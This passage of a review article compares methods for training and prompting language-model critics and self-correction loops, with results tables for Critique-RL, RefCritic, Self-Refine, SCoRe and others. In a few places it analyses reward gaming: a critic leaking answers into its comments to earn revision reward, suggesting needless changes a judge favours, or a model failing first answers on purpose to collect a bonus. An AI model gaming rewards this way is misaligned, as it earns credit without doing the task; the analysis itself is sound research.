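Their solution, Critique-RL, trains judgement before advice. In stage one, the critic earns 1 when its verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and the generator's revision plays no part. In stage two the reward is

(1 if the revision is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right) − β₂ × (drift from the stage-one critic)

The last term penalises the critic for moving far from what it learned in stage one. The developer sets β₁ and β₂. The generator, trained earlier on worked solutions and on revisions that follow critiques, stays frozen throughout.

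Xi and colleagues compared this with simpler training on MATH, a set of competition problems, using Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. The generator and critic started from the same base model.

| Critic's training | Accuracy, 3B | Verdicts right, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Verdicts right, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Example critiques only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
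| Revision reward, as in CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The simpler critics' verdict scores are worse than they look. The 3B generator got 63.1% of the problems wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 63.1% of the time. The critic trained on examples was right only 66.5% of the time.

The combined reward seems to matter more than the order of training. With the 3B model, skipping stage one and starting with the stage-two reward gave 47.6% on MATH, one point below the full method, while stopping after stage one gave 45.9%. The order mattered more on AQuA, a multiple-choice maths set, where skipping stage one gave 53.9%, against 56.7% for the full method.

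### Correct revisions and preferred revisions

Tang and colleagues' method, RefCritic, also bases the reward on both verdicts and revisions, but the critic earns nothing for rejecting a right answer, even if the generator ignores the criticism. A right verdict earns 1, and the critic can earn more only by rejecting a wrong draft. It then also receives λ times the share of the generator's revisions that are right. With λ at 1 and three correct revisions out of five, the total is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

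The critic was trained for 600 steps on verdicts alone, because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, and then for 300 steps with both the verdict and revision rewards. With Qwen2.5-14B as generator, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 14.4% to 18.5% after the verdict steps and to 21.2% at the end. Training on verdicts alone for the last 300 steps gave 19.6%, so the revision reward added only 1.6 points. It added 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on a set of olympiad problems. With a reasoning model as generator, the revision reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but brought no gain on the other two sets.

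Verdicts probably matter so much here because the generator revises only the answers that the critic rejects. With better verdicts, fewer correct answers get revised, even if the critic's advice stays the same. The Qwen critic's comments also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during training, so some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning before the verdict.

Both methods need an answer key, which many tasks lack. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with a judge model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The generator writes five revisions for each critique, and the judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. The critic's reward, called critique utility, is the share of revisions that the judge prefers to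 the original, with ties counting half.

Suppose the judge prefers three of the five revisions in both orders and prefers the original to the other two. The critique wins six of ten comparisons, so its utility is 0.6. If one of the two losing revisions had tied instead, the utility would be 0.7.

Whether 0.6 counts as good depends on the other critiques of the same answer. Yu and colleagues sample four, and train the critic towards

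new probability = old probability × exp(utility ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the average of exp(utility ÷ β) over the four, and β controls how strongly utility counts. Say the utilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with β set to 0.5 for illustration. The exponentials are about 1.49, 2.23, 3.32 and 4.95, and their average is 3.00. The target makes the 0.6 critique only 11% more likely, the 0.8 critique 65% more likely and the 0.2 critique half as likely.

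Critique utility measures improvement rather than correctness, which is what RefCritic's revision reward measures. The judge could prefer all three revisions because they are clearer or closer to the truth, even if all three are still wrong. A critic also gets little credit for leaving a good answer alone. If it approves the answer and the generator changes nothing, every comparison should be a tie, giving a utility of 0.5. A critic that suggests needless changes would score higher if the judge liked them.

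Yu and colleagues tested the critics on conversation, summaries, question answering, maths and code, with five Llama models as generators and GPT-4 as a new judge. Training the Llama-3-8B critic raised utility from 75.8% to 84.3%, compared with 72.6% when generators revised without a critique. On GSM8K, first answers were 42.1% accurate. Accuracy after revision was 54.4% without a critique, 58.1% with the untrained critic and 71.0% with the trained one. An untrained 70-billion-parameter critic did better than the trained 8B critic, at 76.1%.

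Yu and colleagues also trained critics using the judge's preferences between pairs of critiques, ignoring the revisions. This lowered the Llama-3-8B critic's utility to 72.9%. Human preferences between critiques did not reliably predict better revisions either. On question answering, human raters preferred the trained critic's comments to the untrained critic's in 42.5% of cases and the reverse in 22.5%, but they slightly preferred the revisions based on the untrained critic's comments. With only 40 answers per task, that reversal could be chance.

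Developers were still combining training signals for critics in 2026. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, rewards its critic for scoring answers accurately and for writing comments that help a frozen model improve its answers. Comments that don't lead to improvement get no reward, which discourages generic advice. For open-ended writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) bases the reward on the draft, critique and revision. The judge checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it and whether that aspect improved. The draft and revision alone don't show whether the critique caused the improvement.

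Another weakness of rewarding successful revisions is that a critic can earn the reward by solving the problem and putting the answer in its comment. Tang and colleagues screened their starting critiques for leaked solutions, but the revision reward would still reinforce leaks that appeared later. Paul and colleagues' critic for equations could not leak answers because its templates allowed it to name only the type and place of an error.

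### Where the training signal came from

Each method for training these critics to find errors depended on a source that could already distinguish good answers from bad ones.

| Method | Source of the training signal | Help from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues (REFINER) | Correct reasoning steps, damaged by a program | Not needed |
| Akyürek and colleagues (RL4F) | Human or program-made critiques, then reference answers | Not needed |
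| Xie and colleagues (CTRL) | Programming tests | Not needed |
| Xi and colleagues (Critique-RL) | Answer keys | Not needed |
| Tang and colleagues (RefCritic) | Answer keys | Starting critiques from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model |
| Yu and colleagues (RCO) | A judge's preferences | A 72-billion-parameter judge |

The last method may work without the stronger judge. Yu and colleagues got similar results when the untrained critic judged the revisions itself.

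Answer keys and tests could also have trained the generator directly. If that works just as well, training a second model adds work for no benefit. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on the sorting data and got 55.3%, below the 66.1% they reached with a critic. But the critic assisted a different version of GPT-3, so the comparison is weak evidence about training the generator directly.

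Xi and colleagues ran a better test, with the 7B Qwen model on MATH. Reinforcement learning on the generator alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 49.8%. SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' method for training one model to correct itself, reached 56.5%, and the frozen generator with a Critique-RL critic reached 58.4%. The directly trained generator reached only 56.8% with a majority vote over 12 answers, so extra computation at inference does not explain the critic's advantage over it. But the lead over SCoRe is under two points, so most of the benefit came from learning to criticise and revise, which one model could learn nearly as well as two.

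Training the generator better can also make the critic much less useful. Xi and colleagues attached their critic to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On 500 problems from MATH, this generator scored 84.6% alone and 86.6% with the critic. The result shows that a critic has little room to improve a strong generator. It does not show that training on an answer key would have helped the generator as much, because learning from DeepSeek-R1 provides a richer signal.

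Paul and colleagues' smallest generator wrote 34.1% of equations correctly after ordinary training. Training it alongside the critic to respond to feedback raised this to 39.8% with the critic switched off and 47.2% with it on. So a bit under half of the gain remained without a second model running.

The generator can also learn to criticise as part of its own training. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixes programming practice with exercises in judging solutions. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with programming practice alone. The judging exercises helped as a supplement, but training only on them did worse than training only on programming.

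One clear advantage of a separate critic is that developers can attach it to generators they cannot retrain. The gains vary. CTRL's critic raised GPT-4o's CodeContests score by almost five points over five rounds. Xi and colleagues' 7B critic raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on 500 MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%, or about six more correct answers.

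## The case for prompting a single model

Prompting a single model takes only instructions and a few examples, without the training that a separate critic needs. Madaan and colleagues designed Self-Refine to use this advantage. It needs one model and three prompts, so anyone who can send text to a capable model can use it, and a new task requires only new prompts.

### Self-Refine's three prompts

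Each prompt contains worked examples. The generation prompt pairs inputs with outputs, the feedback prompt adds a critique of each output, and the refinement prompt adds the improved version.

1. The model writes a first answer, y₀, from the generation prompt and x.
2. The model writes feedback, fₜ, from the feedback prompt, x and the current answer, yₜ.
3. The surrounding program checks the stopping rule and returns yₜ if the rule is met.
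4. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer, and the program goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the model sees every earlier draft and critique:

yₜ₊₁ = M(refinement prompt, x, y₀, f₀, y₁, f₁, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Madaan and colleagues keep this history in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. They ran at most four rounds in their experiments, stopping sooner if the feedback contained a signal to stop, such as a high enough score.

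The example critiques teach the model to identify the part of the answer that needs work and suggest a concrete change. In one case, the task is to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N, and the first draft adds them one at a time in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and that the program could use the formula n(n+1)/2 instead. For N = 1,000,000, the revised program replaces a million additions with three arithmetic operations.

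Where quality has several aspects, the feedback also includes scores. When the model invented acronyms for paper titles, it rated each one out of 25 for qualities such as ease of pronunciation. In one example the scores over four rounds were 11, 17, 12 and 17. Because a later version can be worse, the program returns the acronym with the highest score.

### Results with GPT-4

Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks in 2023. These are the results for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

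| Task | Measure | First answer | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Comparisons won | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Comparisons won | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Inventing acronyms | Comparisons won | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code readable | Variables with meaningful names | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required words | Coverage of the words | 15.0% | 45.0% |
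| Speeding up programs | Programs made faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Grade-school maths | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The two figures for the conversation task are shares of the same vote, so they don't show a threefold improvement. A language model compared the first reply with the revised one and preferred the revision 74.6% of the time. The paper's own authors also judged 100 conversations, preferring the revision in 54 and the first reply in 16, with 30 ties. They did not know which reply was which, but they might sometimes have guessed, because the revised replies were generally more elaborate.

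The gain in maths was about three problems out of 1,319. The model rarely noticed an error, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Even the small gain may have depended on access to the correct answers. According to one appendix, the maths loop used the correct label to determine when to move on, although another appendix lists a separate test with oracle feedback, in which GPT-4 reached 93.8%. The weak result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that models became less accurate when they revised their reasoning without an answer key.

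### How much the critique contributes

Madaan and colleagues tested whether the critique mattered by replacing it with generic advice, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or by removing it and asking only for revisions.

| Task and model | Specific critique | Generic advice | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
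| Inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Only the sentiment task gives clear evidence for specific critiques. On the programming task, the score for specific critiques has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is more than the difference between specific critiques and none. ChatGPT's first attempts on that task scored 23.9, so even its gain from the full loop was not statistically significant, though GPT-4's gain was.

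Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures and 35 successes from the programming and maths tasks. In 33% of the failures the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6%, about two cases, failed because the model carried out good feedback badly. The critique was partly wrong in a third of the successes, so the model could sometimes correct its output despite flawed feedback.

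This supports the view that the critique is the weakest step, which is the main argument for training a critic. But it doesn't show that training is necessary, since a better feedback prompt might also help. The mix of failures was different in conversation, where the model ignored its feedback in 25% of the sampled cases and introduced a new problem in 20%, and a better critic would do little to prevent either.

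### Giving the first prompt the same instructions

A refinement loop can also look useful because the first prompt left something out. Huang and colleagues found this in a task where the model must write text that includes 20 to 30 given words. The original generation prompt did not clearly ask for all of the words, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. They added an instruction to the generation prompt to include every word and reran the test with GPT-3.5. The scores measure coverage of the required words.

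| Generation prompt | First answer, one model call | After self-correction, seven calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first published | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added instruction | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised coverage by 28.8 points, while six extra calls raised it by 8.1. With the better prompt, the refinement loop lowered coverage. Some of that loss may be less serious than it looks, because the feedback prompt also covers whether the text makes sense, and a revision that dropped an awkward word would lower coverage. But the original claim of improvement was also based on coverage.

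The conversation task had a similar problem. The published generation prompt lists "Interesting" as a desired trait but explains it as "The response is not interesting", and it makes the same mistake with "Engaging". One of its example replies is "That's just the way it is", which the feedback prompt scores 17 out of 30 as an example of a poor reply. GPT-4 therefore wrote its first replies from a flawed prompt, and the loop's gains may have come partly from correcting the effects of those flaws. Huang and colleagues reran only the writing task, so the size of this effect is unknown.

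### A prompted loop for olympiad proofs

A missing instruction is a less likely explanation when the task is a difficult proof. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems each year, worth seven points each, and requires complete proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both solver and verifier, with no training and no tools.

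1. The model writes a solution. The prompt stresses rigour and tells it to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution. This gives it more room to think, since Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens in step 1.
3. In the role of verifier, the model checks each step and writes a report. It separates critical errors, which break the proof, from gaps in justification, and the prompt forbids it to repair either.
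4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes false complaints.
5. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it can reword the proof to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes verification five times, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, failing only on Problem 6. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates models on new competitions. In those tests, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

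The comparison probably overstates what the loop added. Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" for each problem and don't give the number, so their system may have used far more computation than 32 attempts. They also offer the proofs as evidence, without scores from outside graders. In their first experiments, they gave Gemini hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

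Repeated runs help only if the verifier can reject bad proofs. Suppose 5% of runs end with the program accepting a correct proof, 1% end with it accepting a wrong one, and the rest end in rejection. If the program starts again after each rejection, it will accept a proof after about 17 runs on average, and that proof will be correct five times out of six. If the program accepted wrong proofs as often as correct ones, the final proof would be correct only half the time, however many runs the program made.

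Huang and Yang say their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure its error rates. A verifier that misses a flaw 30% of the time would miss it five times in a row only 0.2% of the time, provided the misses were independent. They may not be independent, since the same model could overlook the same flaw for the same reason each time.

MathArena's own test of the loop is stronger evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition held after the code's release. Gemini scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. The competition's date rules out hints and memorised solutions, but the test still doesn't separate the effect of the critiques from that of extra computation.

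### Newer models

Later evidence separates these effects more clearly. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) tested Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model from Nvidia, as released and in two versions with extra training on proofs. One used supervised learning from a stronger model's proofs and critiques, and the other used reinforcement learning. Each version worked alone as generator, critic and corrector on 30 olympiad-level problems.

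In each round, the model wrote 128 proofs and judged each one up to 64 times. If no proof passed every valid judgement, it revised the best 32, four times each, for up to eight rounds. The maximum for a single problem was therefore 1,024 proofs and 65,536 judgements. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar budget for a smaller model at IMO 2025.

Three outside models scored the proofs, with a maximum total of 210 points. The first two columns of scores count only proofs the model itself had accepted. The last column also includes its best proof for each remaining problem.

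| Version of Nemotron 3 Ultra | Accepted in round 1 | Accepted after 8 rounds | Best proof for every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Supervised learning | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |

The released model scored within 18 points of the best trained version. The choice of problems may have put it at a disadvantage, because it had found no acceptable proof for ten of the 30 in a preliminary run.

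The rise from 34 to 145 exaggerates the benefit of revision, because even a good proof earned no points until the model accepted it. The version with reinforcement learning allows a fairer comparison. Its best first-round proofs, accepted or not, scored 135 in a related test. Doubling the number of first attempts raised this only to 139, while the full loop reached 180. The two tests used different generation prompts and selection rules, but they suggest that revision produced gains that extra attempts did not. The released model would need the same comparison before the result could count as evidence for prompting alone.

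Moshkov and colleagues also compared the three versions as critics on 300 proofs. Each version judged every proof eight times and accepted a proof only if all eight judgements were favourable. The released model accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs, compared with 12.4% after reinforcement learning and 4.5% after supervised learning. But it rejected only 22.8% of the right proofs, compared with 64.2% after reinforcement learning and 69.1% after supervised learning.

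Much of this difference comes from strictness. When the two trained versions judged together and a proof needed only 12 favourable judgements out of 16 to pass, they accepted 25.4% of wrong proofs and rejected 30.9% of right ones, which is close to the released model's balance. Strictness is still useful in a loop like this, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a right one usually just adds another round. A prompted critic can become stricter by judging each proof more times, as the released model did with its 64 judgements per proof.

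But more judgements cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. One proof in the test relied on an invalid step, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. All three versions accepted the proof in all eight of their judgements.

Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, describe a prompted system that adds tools and gives copies of one model different jobs, such as planning, writing and reviewing, without changing its weights. Each round starts in a fresh session, with notes from earlier rounds saved in files. On IMO 2026, they compared the system with each company's own coding agent running the same model. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points out of 42 with the company's agent and 32.0 with AutoFyn. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 28.0 to 34.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 40.0 to 42.0, while Claude Fable 5 scored the full 42 with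 both.

These gains came without any training, but they aren't evidence of intrinsic self-correction, because the system searches for counterexamples and checks algebra with software. Hasan and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the gains, and they note that the two set-ups differed in running time, tools and the number of agents.

### Small models

Self-Refine worked poorly with small models from the start. Madaan and colleagues tried it with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that could write a first answer but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when given feedback, it often repeated its answer or made up a conversation instead of revising. When ChatGPT provided the feedback and revisions, accuracy on maths problems rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved about 75% of the same problems by itself, so there was little reason to use it to repair Vicuna's answers.

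Later small models follow instructions better, but their critiques can still be poor. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, logic and questions about sport. After a wrong answer, the model received its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint that was not supposed to reveal the answer. It then answered the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points.

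Even this gain is inflated, because the program used oracle feedback to retry only the wrong answers. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, often because the models repeated themselves or made unrelated statements. Because harder problems could produce both long hints and failures, the authors checked 100 examples of similar difficulty and found that the long hints were still mostly noisy and unsuccessful.

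Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's hint test is better evidence that small models write poor critiques than that they cannot revise. Their conclusion that a model that fails with the correct answer in view is unlikely to correct itself without it goes too far, because the test also requires the model to explain a mistake without giving away the answer. On the second attempt, the model sees this hint but not its earlier reasoning. In an ordinary self-refinement loop, a model can reread its draft and fix a mistake that it could not have explained in a hint. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the eight models in the hint test, corrected about a third of its wrong answers in Zhang's tests of intrinsic self-correction.

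### Restating the task before revising

If the critique is the weak part, a prompted loop could replace it with a restatement of the task. In *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model gives a first answer, then writes a template that lists the important quantities, the rules and the general type of problem. It uses this template to write a new answer.

They tested one round of this on number puzzles, word sorting, checkmate-in-one chess problems, and two years of AIME problems. The table shows average accuracy across the five sets.

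| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Restating the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |

Self-Refine lowered the average for both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 initially scored 84.7% on the number puzzles. Self-Refine made 45% of its right answers wrong, compared with 13% for restating the task. Restating the task also corrected 80% of the wrong answers, compared with 33% for Self-Refine. One possible reason is that asking for criticism encourages the model to find fault with a correct answer, while asking it to describe the problem doesn't.

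The objection about first prompts applies here too, since a model could analyse the task before drafting any answer. Wan and colleagues tried using the restating prompt to produce the final answer directly, without a separate template, and this did worse on both AIME sets. A separate template therefore seems to help, but it is less clear that the first draft does. The biggest gains also came on puzzles and word sorting, where following a fixed procedure helps a lot. None of the models tested was recent by 2026, and the two reasoning models gained only three and five points.

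A small model can also use a template taken from another model. For each task, Wan and colleagues took a template that had helped GPT-4o-mini correct a wrong answer and gave it to the other models. Llama averaged 62% with these templates, up from 44% with its own, and Qwen averaged 28%, up from 22%. On word sorting, however, Qwen did better with its own templates, scoring 66% rather than 49%. This approach needs a second model only once per task, but choosing a template that worked requires knowing the right answers.

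Wan and colleagues report that Qwen with a borrowed template also beat three models fine-tuned for self-correction. Their AIME results are too small to rank the methods in general. In the first round on the 30 problems from 2024, Qwen with the borrowed template corrected four wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. S²R, a model trained by reinforcement learning to check and correct itself, corrected one and changed three from right to wrong.

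## The case for training one model to criticise and correct itself

Developers could train the generator to criticise and correct its own work with the same answer keys and tests they would use to train a separate critic. Supporters of this middle position accept that instructions alone are too weak, but see no need to run a second model.

Saunders and colleagues tried an early form of this approach in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using data from human labellers to train a model to write critiques that would help people judge answers. Labellers who saw the model's critiques reported more flaws, though most of the extra ones were minor, and they edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. But the labellers still decided which critiques were worth using. Nobody does that in a self-refinement loop, so the model also has to learn when its own criticism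 is right.

### Why copying good corrections fails

The obvious way to teach self-correction is to train a model on successful corrections. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 and tested the trained models on 500 MATH problems. One dataset contained cases where the model had corrected its own wrong answer. Another, adapted from Welleck and colleagues' method, paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone.

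The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from the shares of problems that Kumar and colleagues report. The last row shows their own method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

| Training | First answer | After revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
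| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After training only on its successful corrections, the model still changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right answers prevented most of these errors, but also made the model less likely to change any answer. When the examples were added to the wrong–right pairs instead, the model neither corrected wrong answers nor spoiled right ones, which Kumar and colleagues call "behaviour collapse".

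The other problem is that the trained model makes different mistakes from those in the data. As training on the wrong–right pairs continued, the model got better at correcting first answers from the original model and worse at correcting its own. In programming, training on pairs also raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs, from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But revising its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, lowered that model's success rate from 56.1% to 54.3%.

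In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this mismatch over three rounds of training. Their third-round Qwen model scored 32.5% when criticising second-round solutions and 24.8% on its own third-round solutions. But the third-round solutions may simply have been harder to criticise, since the first-round model also scored lower on them than on second-round solutions (19.6% against 24.8%). A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Accuracy rose and then fell during training when Bao and colleagues fixed the first answers in advance, but it rose and then levelled off when the model wrote fresh answers throughout.

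### How SCoRe trains revision

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of outdated mistakes, because the model practises on answers it has just written, but it doesn't prevent collapse. On the training problems, a model can do equally well by learning to improve its first answer or by learning to get the first answer right and then repeat it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

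SCoRe therefore has two stages. In both, the model answers a problem, is told in a fixed instruction that its answer might contain an error, and answers again without writing a critique.

1. Only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model cannot succeed by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise.
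2. Both answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus.

If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, then

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

If α is 2, for example, correcting a wrong first answer earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while two right answers earn 2 and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Because a correction earns more than two right answers, the bonus seems to encourage the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. The results show no sign of this, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

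The bonus and the first stage both helped. Accuracy after revision was 64.4% with the full method, 62.6% without the bonus and 61.4% without the first stage.

Kumar and colleagues' headline result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which is the difference between the 4.4 points of accuracy that the SCoRe model gained by revising its answers and the 11.2 points that the original model lost. A more useful baseline is the original model trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once, which got 61.8% right on its first attempt. SCoRe's revised answers were 2.6 points more accurate than that, but they required a second attempt.

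The second attempt seems a good use of computation. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers, each revised once by the model, raised it by 10.5. At SCoRe's recovery and harm rates, revision would break even at a first-attempt accuracy of about 86%, though those rates come from only 29 repaired and 7 spoiled answers.

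On HumanEval, the gain came entirely from revision. The SCoRe model's first programs were no better than the original model's (52.4% against 53.7%), but its second attempts reached 64.6%. Both Gemini models in these experiments are now old, and Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision. The idea of rewarding the change between answers is still in use. *ReCrit* (2026) applies it to scientific questions, with a different reward for each combination of right and wrong answers before and after revision.

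### Rewarding critiques as well as answers

A SCoRe model revises its first answer without writing down what was wrong with it. Other methods train one model to write a critique as well, which gives it a chance to identify the error before revising.

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to criticise and correct its own solutions by fine-tuning it to imitate step-by-step critiques. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the first batch. Llama then criticised its own solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo took over when Llama repeatedly failed. The researchers kept a critique of a wrong solution only if it found an error and led to a correct answer, and a critique of a correct solution only if it found no errors.

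Training raised the accuracy of the model's first answers on MATH from 50.4% to 57.6%. Criticising and revising those answers, with repeated attempts where necessary, added only 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. On GSM8K, training raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.7%, and revision raised it to 93.3%. So practising criticism can improve first answers, although some of the gain may have come from imitating GPT-4-Turbo. The critiques were more useful for choosing among answers. When the model wrote 512 solutions to each MATH problem, discarding those it judged wrong before a majority vote raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.4%.

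Bao and colleagues' method, SCOP, uses reinforcement learning and gives each part of the loop its own reward:

- The first solution earns 1 if it is right.
- The critique earns the share of later corrections that are right, minus 1 if a set of hand-written rules detects an invented claim.
- The correction earns 1 plus a bonus if it is right.

For example, if the model writes eight corrections after a critique and six are right, the critique earns 0.75. If the rules also find an invented claim, the score drops to −0.25. Before this training, the model learns the format from critiques and corrections written by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

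These results are for 500 MATH problems, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the base model. The recovery and harm rates are again calculated from reported shares of all problems.

| Method | First answer | After revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong–right pairs | 73.9% | 72.6% | 17% | 8% |
| Critic-CoT | 72.7% | 74.6% | 26% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 72.1% | 74.8% | 28% | 7% |
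| SCOP | 71.3% | 76.6% | 41% | 9% |

SCOP corrected many more wrong answers than the other methods, but also changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones. Its first answers were the least accurate of the four methods, so its final answers beat the best first answers from any method by only 2.7 points. The size of this lead is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives SCOP 78.6% on what appears to be the same test, while the other methods' scores are identical in both tables. Without the critique reward, SCOP's average over four maths sets fell from 78.4% to 73.2%, which suggests that rewarding only the answers loses much of the benefit.

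The critique can also serve mainly as a training aid. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one Qwen3 model as both generator and critic. When an attempt fails, the model writes a critique and tries again. The critique receives a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds, and otherwise a reward equal to any improvement in the score. The method then trains the model to produce the better attempt without the critique in its prompt.

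Some words in the better attempt make sense only to a reader of the critique, and training on them would teach the model to guess. Lin and colleagues therefore weight each token (a word or part of one):

weight = probability without the critique ÷ probability with the critique

A token with a probability of 0.6 after the critique and 0.3 without it gets a weight of 0.5. If its probability without the critique is only 0.03, its weight is 0.05 and it has almost no effect on training. A cap prevents very large weights.

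The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 75.3% on five maths sets without using critiques, compared with 68.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.3% for Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that trains on critiques. Across household tasks, online shopping and questions that require searching, the averages were 57.8%, 52.8% and 56.6%, in the same order. Critique-GRPO thus achieved most of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning without training the critic.

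In ICRL, the model writes a critique only after the environment has reported a failure. It therefore learns to advise on fixing wrong answers, but gets no practice in recognising when an answer is right and should be left unchanged.

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) focus on training a model to judge its own reasoning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model follows each reasoning step with a short comment and a score of 1 for right or 0 for wrong. It receives one reward for a right final answer and another for a right verdict on that answer. The verdict reward affects only the critique tokens, because otherwise the model might obtain it by writing answers that are easy to judge.

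After learning from GPT-5's critiques, the model rejected only 11.4% of its wrong answers and accepted 98.8% of the right ones. Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward raised the rejection rate for wrong answers to 21.2% but lowered the acceptance rate for right answers to 95.7%. Adding the reward raised the rejection rate to 42.6% and lowered the acceptance rate to 89.8%.

These critiques did not make the answers more accurate. The model averaged 48.4% on five maths sets with critiques and 48.5% when told to omit them. The original model scored 41.2%, but Xu and colleagues did not report accuracy for a model trained by reinforcement learning without the verdict reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning could explain the whole gain.

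### Comparisons with separate weights

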